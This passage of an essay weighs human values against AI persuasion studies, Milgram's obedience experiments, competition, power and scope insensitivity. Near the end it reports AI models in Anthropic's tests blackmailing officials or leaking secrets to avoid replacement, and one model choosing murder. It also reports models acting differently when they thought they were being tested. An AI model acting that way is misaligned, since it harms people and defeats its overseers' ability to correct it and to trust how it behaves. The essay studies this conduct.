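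Another participant tried answering with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and experience. On this principle, you may shut the game down if you save it and might one day resume it, and identical copies are expendable. Dai tested the principle on two different creatures in separate computers. The first can blow up the second's computer for a small reward. If they have had no contact, the first doesn't lose access to any knowledge by doing this, so the principle seems to allow the killing. But if the first can read the second's mind, and the second is in endless agony, the principle seems to forbid killing the second because its experiences are irreplaceable. Dai concluded that the principle ignores whether the creatures' experiences are good or bad. The participant answered that it was meant only to make sense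 of a range of realistic cases.

This exchange supports cousin_it more than it might seem to. Dai refuted a tidy principle reached through reflection, using cases that work because nearly everyone recoils from casual murder and endless agony. Instinct is no help with random seeds, but hardly anybody needs a theory to object to torture, even inside a computer. It makes sense to rely on instinct to rule out things that people have always been able to do to one another, such as mass killing, and to use reflection where people have no instinctive response.

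Dai also suggested that intuition and reasoning should act as checks on each other. When they disagree, we feel confused, and that confusion is a reason to stop. How much protection this gives depends on whether they fail together. Suppose someone's intuition misses one bad argument in ten, and so does their reasoning. If the misses are unrelated, only 1 bad argument in 100 gets past both, but if the person reasons only to justify what they already feel, 1 in 10 does. Dai noted that people often reason towards convenient conclusions, and that they can be so confident in either their intuition or their reasoning that they override the other.

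Even the better of these invented figures isn't reassuring if a manipulator can keep trying. With 300 different arguments, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the manipulator has a 95% chance that at least one works. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases in which human manipulators have already found such arguments, and doubted that our defences would hold against anything much better at searching for them.

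### What evolution got people to want

People already live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved, so we can look at how well their motives have carried over. The standard example is contraception. For most of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children. When people became able to have sex without having children, many did, which suggests that evolution failed to make them care about reproduction itself.

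*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* replies that this account is incomplete. Plenty of people stop using contraception because they want children, and some go through fertility treatment to have them. People also adopt, try to prevent wars and buy malaria nets for strangers on other continents, which does little or nothing to spread their genes. Many people who worry about AI would be relieved if an AI only moderately pursued the goal its makers gave it and was mostly kind.

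One reader offered sperm donation as a counterexample. A man willing to travel to a few clinics, or to advertise online, can father hundreds of children at almost no cost. If he has 200 instead of 2, his reproductive success rises by 9,900%. The gene variants that let adults digest milk gave an advantage of roughly 5%, and they spread about as fast as any known in human evolution. Yet almost no men donate sperm on this scale. The essayist agreed that people don't maximise their descendants, but found it interesting that they still have some when they could easily have none.

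Another reader objected that the desire for children is no closer to evolution's "goal" than the desire for sex. Both are feelings that happened to produce descendants in the past. The desire for children often leads parents to put everything into one or two, when having fifteen and raising eight to adulthood might spread more genes. (Somebody else doubted this, since eight half-starved children might never find partners.)

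Kindness has a different problem as an example of success, which is that we chose it as evolution's target after seeing the result. We like kindness because we are human, and we notice that humans are often kind, so we conclude that evolution succeeded. By the same reasoning, a training process that accidentally produced a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would count as successful alignment to paperclips.

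That objection is decisive against the inference that AI developers will hit the targets they choose. It matters less for judging people, because we can ask whether kindness survives new conditions regardless of how it arose. The evidence is mixed. Modern people still look after their children and often help strangers. One reader observed that blind people presumably miss many of the sights that trigger innate rewards, yet seem to care about others as much as anyone does. Human concern for others can therefore survive at least that change. But another reader pointed out that people are far kinder to each other than to creatures that can't retaliate. Few people are vegan, for example. If someone is about to gain great power over other people, how they treat animals may be a better guide to how they will use it than how they treat their neighbours.

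### Status and approval

Some people think status, meaning a person's respect and rank among others, is a much better example of a lasting goal that evolution gave people. A LessWrong writer who took this view compared it with male sexual attraction, which responds to features people can sense directly, such as smooth skin, and doesn't weaken when a man learns that an attractive woman is infertile. Status has no such fixed list of features. Depending on where people live, it may come from money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success, and people work for decades in careers that didn't exist when the desire evolved. They even want prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Later sections cover more dangerous cases, including fighter pilots who took deadly risks when a former comrade received public honours.

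Several readers objected that status explained too much, so here too the target could be chosen afterwards. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he is raising his standing among them, and if he stays at work, we can say he is after a promotion. We would need to be able to predict from the idea which he will do. A defender answered that it at least predicts he will do one of the few things likely to raise his status, out of the many that wouldn't, which is a real but weak prediction. The writer could also offer little more than "eye-balling" to tell whether modern status-seeking is the old desire working well in new surroundings or a distorted version of it. The writer later called the post badly written and defended a narrower claim, that evolution can make an abstract idea into something people plan their lives around.

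Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, doubts that people need a concept of status to seek it. A boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams of being a film star may see no connection between the two wishes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes proposes that both come from an innate "Approval Reward". When you and another person are paying attention to each other, you feel good if they seem to feel good and bad if they seem to feel bad. The brain then extends this to situations where you only imagine what somebody would think of you.

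On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward explains much of ordinary decency. People follow social norms and take pride in doing so even when nobody is watching, because an imagined audience is enough to motivate them. Approval Reward also explains how people stick to long plans. Byrnes argues that someone saving for a car they will buy in three months is rewarded for the sacrifice now, because they already feel proud of the plan and are probably telling their friends about it. Most of the desires that people endorse on reflection come from Approval Reward too, and are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds.

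Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis and hasn't worked out all the details of how it would operate in the brain. If it is right, it makes Dai's problem harder in one respect. The motive would carry over to new conditions very well, but what it makes people do would depend on whom they admire. It wouldn't protect a person's current values, because people tend to want a change of heart if it would impress their idols. The same desire for approval could keep a doctor honest in one social circle and help turn a recruit into a fanatic in another. Byrnes has also raised the possibility that future technology will get everyone addicted to sycophantic digital friends, whose approval would take no effort to earn.

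It would also mean that reflection is less independent of our surroundings than Wei Dai's first posts assumed. Dai seems to have moved towards this view. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai wrote that morality is in large part a status game, and that people seldom discuss this because admitting it would lower their own status. Dai also still thought that nobody knew the right way to reflect on values. If both points are right, giving people more time to think will help only when those they want to impress care about getting the answer right.

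### Are people easy to persuade?

Most of Dai's argument concerns technology that didn't exist in 2018, but researchers can now test part of the worry about persuasive arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to test whether AI could persuade people better than skilled human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

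The AI beat all the human persuaders, who included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
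| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When it had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, as the debaters did, its advantage over them disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

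Most worryingly, accuracy seemed to matter little. Across the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. These are correlations, since the experiment didn't assign people to hear true or false claims. Still, they fit Dai's prediction that wrong arguments can be persuasive, and they make it doubtful that careful reasoning did much to filter out such arguments, perhaps because nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

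However, the AI's influence was limited, and most of it didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

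These participants had also signed up to talk about a topic someone else chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of two versions for the next eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other was an ordinary version, and at the end some of its users had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

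Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, and the effect of the hidden persuasion could easily be zero.

The hidden campaign failed partly because people rarely encountered it. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics after a slow start, but 40% of the target group never saw the message. Those who did see it moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passing mentions also made a weak argument, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

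This is reassuring about secret manipulation, at least of the kind Velez and colleagues tried. They deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be more persuasive, so a determined company might persuade people more effectively. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change. They point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by checking whether its answers to the same questions had become more political. That weakens Dai's claim that attackers have the advantage, since a defender may be able to spot a pattern across many conversations that no single user would notice.

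The study is less reassuring about human judgement. Participants could tell that the open conversation was an attempt to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations more persuasive in intent than a neutral chat, but it still shifted their views about ten times as much as the hidden campaign did. So people were protected in everyday use mostly because they seldom had a long, one-sided conversation about politics. That protection is missing in Dai's example of somebody who asks an AI for help with a moral question, because the user starts the conversation and wants to hear the argument.

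## Experiments on pressure: authority, haste, competition and large rewards

People can also do things they believe are wrong when they are following orders, running late, trying to beat a rival or hoping for a bonus. Psychologists and economists have put ordinary volunteers under each of these pressures in the laboratory, where researchers can vary the pressure and keep most other things the same. If the LessWrong commenter is right, the volunteers should act noticeably worse as the pressure rises.

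### Orders from an authority

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men, aged 20 to 50, for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how each man drew lots with a mild-mannered accountant for the roles of teacher and learner. The accountant was working for Milgram, who had rigged the draw so that the volunteer was always the teacher. The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and told the volunteer to give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches were marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then just "XXX". The accountant received no shocks, but each volunteer felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand, which made the machine more convincing.

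At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the volunteer to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the volunteer balked, the experimenter gave up to four prompts in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the volunteer still refused after the fourth.

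Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2% of people would go all the way to 450 volts. Of the 40 men tested, 26 did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who refused, nine did so just after hearing the learner pound on the wall, and everyone who got beyond 375 volts continued to the end. Many were obviously distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 laughed or smiled nervously. An encyclopedia salesman had such a violent fit of laughter that Milgram halted the session.

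This was one of 23 versions that Milgram ran. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which going to 450 volts counted as obedience. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went that far, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (73%) |
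| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number for questions | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two experimenters give conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
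| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |

When participants could choose the voltage themselves, only 1 in 40 went up to the maximum, so hardly any of them wanted to hurt the learner. Participants could also resist the experimenter fairly easily once somebody else had done it first. Milgram tested women in a separate version, and they obeyed exactly as often as the men in the first experiment.

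Smaller differences in obedience between versions of Milgram's experiment may mean very little. Milgram ran one procedure, in which the learner mentions heart trouble at the start, with two sets of actors. With the first set, 26 of 40 participants obeyed, and with the second, 20 of 40 did. A gap of 15 percentage points can therefore come from chance or from the actors' personalities. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together, eight features made a reliable difference, including how close the participant was to the learner, whether the experimenter was in the room, and whether other people refused. The learner's heart trouble and the prestige of the building made no reliable difference.

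Most of the men in the first experiment failed by the standard of common-sense morality. They believed the shocks were very painful, rating the last ones at 13.4 on a 14-point scale, although the experimenter had assured them that there would be no permanent damage. Their failure was therefore mainly one of values. It was unusual because the men cared enough about the learner not to hurt him when they were free to choose, but not enough to contradict a stern experimenter.

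That conclusion depends on whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram thought nearly all of them did. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports the opposite. Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, has also analysed unpublished data from the experiments. She says in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Perhaps disbelief made it easier to continue. But participants reported their beliefs afterwards, and a man who had just gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. If disbelief did make people more likely to continue, Milgram's figures exaggerate how many would obey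 when the harm was real.

The basic result has held up in partial replications. Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the whole procedure, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) tested 70 adults only up to 150 volts, where the learner first demands to stop. In Milgram's version, 79% of those who passed that point continued to the end. Burger's participants obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* describes a 2015 Polish replication that found higher obedience than Milgram's, though at lower voltages.

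Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran another version in Poland with 80 people. Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything, and they wondered whether people who had taught the learner would feel more responsible for his mistakes. Of those who only tested the learner, 36 of 40 went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 who had taught him first. This difference could easily be chance, although the people who had taught him needed more prompting. If 79% of the 36 had gone on to 450 volts, that would have been about 71% of the people who only tested the learner. The true figure would probably be lower, because they removed the learner's demand to leave, which makes passing 150 volts a weaker sign of what someone would do next.

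### Blind obedience or a shared purpose?

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and stop feeling responsible for what they do. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) reject this explanation (this is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*). They argue that the participants were "engaged followers" who identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science. On this account, people do terrible things for authorities because they have come to see those things as virtuous, and they are responsible for what they do.

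Their neatest evidence comes from the experimenter's four prompts. Participants tended to continue when he said that the experiment required it, but they typically refused at the fourth prompt, when he said that they had no choice. If they were blindly obeying orders, they should have done the reverse, since only the fourth prompt was a direct order. But the experimenter used the prompts in sequence, so only people who had already resisted the first three heard the fourth. They were the most reluctant participants, and they might have refused whatever he said next. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prompt contradicted an assurance that people could leave whenever they liked, which was reason enough to refuse.

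Haslam and Reicher also note that obedience fell when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, where the science presumably seemed less impressive. But 19 of 40 people obeyed in Bridgeport, only one fewer than in the second run of the same procedure at Yale, so the move itself may have had no effect.

Their statistical evidence comes from people who read about Milgram's versions and judged how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the judges expected more identification with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski object that in one of the versions with the most obedience, the judges expected participants to identify more with the learner. The theory could still be right about which versions produce more obedience, so this objection isn't decisive. A bigger worry is that the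 judges included academic social psychologists, who may well have already known which versions produced the most obedience.

Direct tests have had mixed results:

- Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, gave people an online task loosely modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, people continued for longer if they thought they were helping neuroscience than if they thought they were helping social science, which they were expected to find less scientific. A third study did not reproduce this.
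- Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged five of Milgram's versions with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character without knowing what was coming. Actors who identified more with the experimenter gave stronger shocks, but 14 is a very small number of people.
- Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, had 70 people give each other real, mildly painful shocks, and found no link between identifying with the experimenter and refusing her orders.

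Le and Caspar's experiment removes the doubt about whether participants believed in the shocks. Each person heard 64 orders to shock a partner and 32 orders not to, and could see the partner's hand twitch on a screen. The experimenter did not argue with anyone who refused. At least 49 of the 70 disobeyed more than five times, so most people refused repeatedly when the harm was real and visible and nobody pressed them to continue. However, participants swapped roles halfway through, which gave the first person a selfish reason to go easy on the second. The test of identification was less powerful because it compared two groups of 35, and a comparison of that size is more likely than not to miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

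Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 of the original recordings to see whether participants followed the rest of the memory test. The full sequence for a wrong answer was to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer. No participant who went to 450 volts completed every step throughout. These participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused, counting only the sequences before they stopped giving shocks.

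Obedient participants often read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't hear it and would almost certainly be shocked again. According to Robbins in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, they did this in 28.7% of the sequences with protests, compared with 9.4% for the other participants. Longer sessions don't explain the gap, because the obedient participants did it more often at every point where the learner protested. The experimenter, who sat nearby, rarely corrected anyone.

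Robbins takes the tapes as a reason to ask whether the obedient participants were aligned with the experimenter or the experiment. People devoted to science would presumably have taken more care over the experiment, and people simply following instructions would have followed all of them. The best answer may be that participants were aligned with what the experimenter seemed to want from moment to moment. They may also have been too upset to concentrate. The tapes can't settle this because they don't record participants' reasons for acting as they did.

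Much of the evidence is consistent with people obeying to avoid an awkward confrontation. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison in which about 11% of participants went to 450 volts when they could stop without a confrontation, against about 55% when they couldn't. This explanation also fits the sharp fall in obedience when the experimenter left the room, and the even sharper fall when other teachers refused first. Embarrassment is easier to prevent than wickedness or zeal. A hospital that wants nurses to question dangerous orders, for instance, can give them a way to do so without a confrontation at the bedside.

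### Haste

People in a hurry may do wrong without anybody telling them to. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent each of 40 Princeton theology students to another building to give a short talk, and told some of them to hurry. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed person slumped by the side of the road. Some of the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger whom two religious men have passed by.

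Students in a hurry were more likely to walk past. Stanford SPARQ, a centre that summarises psychological research for practical use, reports that 63% of unhurried students stopped. The subject of the talk made no significant difference. The experiment is famous for the irony of this second finding, but the evidence for it is weaker. With about 20 students preparing each talk, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 30 percentage points, so thinking about the Good Samaritan might have made students considerably more likely to help.

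It is also unclear whether this was a failure of judgement or of values. Stanford SPARQ suggests that people with time to spare notice more of their surroundings. A student who didn't notice that the stranger was ill failed in judgement, while one who saw that the stranger needed help but put punctuality first failed in values. Even the second student's choice is partly defensible, because people were waiting for the talk, and haste forced a choice between obligations that an unhurried person could have met one after the other.

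Psychologists have tested haste on a much larger scale in experiments with money. In a 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, people in groups of four could keep their money or contribute to a common project that benefited everyone. Those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait, and the researchers concluded that our first impulse is to cooperate. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment in a *Registered Replication Report*, with all methods and analyses fixed in advance. When they included every participant, the results were consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation.

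The original difference seems to have come from the 2012 analysis dropping the many participants who missed the deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues also dropped participants who missed it, they found a gap of 10.4 percentage points, not far from the original 15.3. Suppose, for example, that half of people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 50%, and haste changes nobody's decision. If you drop everyone who misses the deadline, the hurried group contains only quick deciders and gives 70% on average. The group told to wait still includes everyone, because both quick and slow deciders can wait, so it gives 60% on average. Haste then appears to raise giving by 10 points even though it had no effect.

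This is consistent with Darley and Batson's study, which tested something quite different. Helping a stranger would have made their students late, whereas dividing money generously takes no longer than dividing it selfishly. The money game also contains nothing that a hurried person might fail to notice. So haste probably doesn't make people more selfish or more generous in general. When it does harm, the more likely reasons are that people overlook things or think they don't have time to do the right thing.

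### Competition

Competition makes people behave slightly worse on average, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of competition. Edward Lazear's work on tournaments gives economists a clear theory of one way this happens. A tournament here is any contest in which pay depends on doing better than other people, such as competition for a promotion.

In a simple version of the model, two equally able workers compete for a prize worth P more than the loser gets. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s, which reduces the other's measured output. Luck also plays a part. The first worker wins if

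e₁ − s₂ + luck₁ > e₂ − s₁ + luck₂,

which is the same as

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > luck₂ − luck₁.

A unit of sabotage therefore improves your chances exactly as much as a unit of work. Call that improvement g, and suppose that effort costs you e²/2 and sabotage costs you ks²/2, where k covers guilt and the risk of getting caught as well as the trouble involved. Each worker then does best by choosing

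e = Pg and s = Pg/k.

Doubling the prize doubles the sabotage, even though the workers' scruples haven't changed. The employer gets effort minus sabotage, e − s, from each worker. With k = 2, sabotage cancels half of everybody's effort, and if k is below 1, a bigger prize reduces output. Paying workers a fixed amount for each item they produce avoids the problem, because nobody gains when a colleague does badly. Lazear suggested making pay more equal where workers can easily harm each other.

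When both workers sabotage each other, each still wins half the time, as they would if neither did, so both would gain from a rule against it. The problem is therefore partly a coordination failure. But the model also treats conscience as a deterrent that a large enough prize will outweigh. It leaves out people who would refuse to sabotage anyone however large the prize, and some people would. They will lose more often than they win against people willing to sabotage, which is one way promotion can come to favour the unscrupulous.

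Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm observed the sabotage directly in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010). Their participants prepared letters and addressed envelopes by hand, then assessed one another's work. An independent assessor also checked the envelopes, so the researchers could tell unfair assessments from accurate ones. When there was a prize for the best worker, people gave their rivals unfairly low assessments. A prize made people work harder if their rivals had no say in the result, but less hard if their rivals did, apparently because they expected to be marked down.

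Whether markets corrupt people is more controversial. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people a choice between money and the life of a real laboratory mouse. More people gave up the money to save the mouse when they decided alone than when buyers and sellers bargained over it. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced this difference but noticed that people in the market had traded for several rounds, while those who decided alone had chosen only once. When they separated the two factors, they found that repetition eroded people's morals and the market did not. If that is right, markets are dangerous mainly because people in them face the same choice repeatedly. Milgram's participants also faced a similar choice repeatedly, since each switch on the shock machine was only 15 volts higher than the one before.

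This dispute shows how much can depend on a detail of the design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by testing many designs at once. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and ran the 45 that the teams completed. In total, 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design, and half of them competed. The researchers published every experiment they ran, so null results could not go unreported.

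The designs differed widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and earned £0.10 for each answer they reported, and those who competed could earn another £0.70 by reporting more than a stranger did. The measure of immorality was how much participants exaggerated. In another, those who competed tried to win £10 by moving more sliders into position than 24 other people, and all participants then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third offered only symbolic medals, and participants could then pay a little to raise or lower other participants' earnings.

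On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This effect is so small that a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor only about 52% of the time.

Huber and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for chance, the true effect of competition had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, much larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition makes behaviour worse in about 69% of designs and better in the rest, and in about one design in ten the harm is greater than 0.3 standard deviations. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could have found that competition makes behaviour worse, makes it better or has no effect.

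Nobody has worked out which experimental designs make competition harm moral behaviour. Huber and colleagues sorted them by the type of moral behaviour, whether winners received money, and whether behaving badly helped people to win, but these differences together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The results also don't clearly support Lazear's theory, which predicts that competition does more harm when cheating improves people's chances of winning. The 26 designs in which it did showed no clear difference from the other 19, though 45 designs are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

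The average may also be a little too high. In four designs, competitors and non-competitors dropped out at different rates, which can bias a comparison. Without those four, the average harm falls to 0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear evidence of harm when analysed separately. So the most careful test available supports the claim that competition can make people behave worse, but not that it usually makes them much worse.

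### Large rewards and power

The best-known experiment on large rewards tested how they affect performance, not whether they corrupt people. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy and colleagues had villagers in India play games that needed memory, concentration or dexterity. Some played for small prizes, others for moderate ones, and the rest for prizes worth several months of ordinary spending, which the researchers could afford because incomes were so low. The people playing for the largest prizes did worst. In a related experiment with American students, a larger reward made people faster at tapping keys but worse at arithmetic.

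The villagers had every reason to do their best and nobody to cheat, so this was a failure of skill, closest to a failure of judgement, and not of values. The LessWrong commenter worried that enormous rewards would make people want the wrong things, but they may also make people worse at getting what they want. This is a reason to doubt that high stakes will make leaders more careful. Leaders may well try harder, but trying harder helps much more with tapping keys than with arithmetic, and most of what leaders do is more like arithmetic. Still, the villagers had never played for such large sums, whereas a surgeon or a general has had years to get used to pressure.

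Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested power more directly in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. Giving leaders more power, through either more followers or more options to choose from, made them more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

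In a second study, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders over a series of decisions. More honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high natural levels of testosterone. The link with testosterone is a correlation from a single study of this size, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

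This is the clearest case of value failure among these experiments, because the leaders had no orders, deadline or rival to blame and knew exactly what each option would do to their followers. Bendahan and colleagues' results also suggest that giving great power to people who had behaved honestly in junior posts would help at first, but less over time. Unlike most real leaders, however, the leaders in the experiment could not be voted out, sued or embarrassed in the newspapers.

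### What short sessions with small stakes leave out

Almost all of these experiments offered small rewards. In the examples from Huber and colleagues, people could gain only pennies or a few pounds by acting immorally. Lazear's model predicts sabotage in proportion to the prize, so a small effect at £10 could be much larger when the prize is a chief executive's job. Most people may also have rules they wouldn't break for either prize. Experiments with small stakes can't distinguish between these possibilities, because someone who won't cheat for £0.70 may be incorruptible or may just think £0.70 isn't worth it.

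Short experiments could either overstate or understate the harm people do under pressure. Milgram's participants had no warning, no time to think and nobody to consult, and some of those who went to 450 volts would surely have refused given a night to think about it. But an hour is too short for people to build a career on the harm they do, or to acquire colleagues who regard it as normal. Experiments on bankers' honesty come closer to this by studying people who already belong to a profession. Bartling and colleagues found that repetition wears down people's resistance, which suggests that a single session understates what happens over years.

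When an experiment assigns people to conditions at random, the pressure must have caused any difference beyond chance. But in real life, people choose their pressures. Those who enjoy beating others apply for competitive jobs, and those who find such jobs repellent leave. The average effect of competition on 18,123 people recruited online may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the few who reach the top of an investment bank or an army.

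Participants also know they are in an experiment, even when they don't know its purpose, and can reasonably assume that a university won't let them kill anyone. Researchers who test AI systems face a related problem. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, AI models played company assistants, and in some cases blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Perry found the opposite among Milgram's participants, who behaved better if they believed the learner was in pain. The results may differ because an AI model has a motive to look good in a test, whereas Milgram's participants could treat their suspicion that nobody was in pain as permission to continue.

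The 2026 article *From 8B to Frontier* extended such tests to 22 models. Several recent OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved 0–1% of the time, even after being told that no human would review their actions, while a DeepSeek model chose murder every time in a scenario that allowed it. These figures would be much easier to interpret if we knew how often office workers would misbehave in the same position. That would be difficult to measure, because a researcher would have to convince people that they were about to lose their jobs and then give them the means to blackmail somebody.

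The same obstacle affects the study of any serious wrongdoing. No ethics board would approve an experiment in which a volunteer might really kill someone, so researchers have to study past events to learn how people, including those who commit atrocities under orders, behave when lives depend on it.

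## Experiments and surveys on abstraction: large numbers, distance and complex systems

Milgram's participants could hear what they were doing to the learner. People making many other important choices get no such signal, because those affected are too numerous to picture, too far away to see, or at the end of a long chain of causes. The LessWrong commenter thought decent people could choose terribly in these conditions even when nothing tempted them. Researchers can use small donations, fake machines and imaginary breweries to test this without frightening anyone.

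### Large numbers

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to claim damages on behalf of people who would never visit the coast but still cared about it. The likely method was contingent valuation, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for a public benefit, and Exxon hired economists to examine it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. Each person read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

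| Birds saved | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only 10%. Economists call this scope insensitivity. The offers varied so much that the true gap between the average offers for the largest and smallest programmes could be as much as about $37, which would still be very little for another 198,000 birds. Desvousges had expected the survey to pass the test. Exxon stood to gain if it failed, though Kevin Boyle, another of the economists, writes that the company put no pressure on them.

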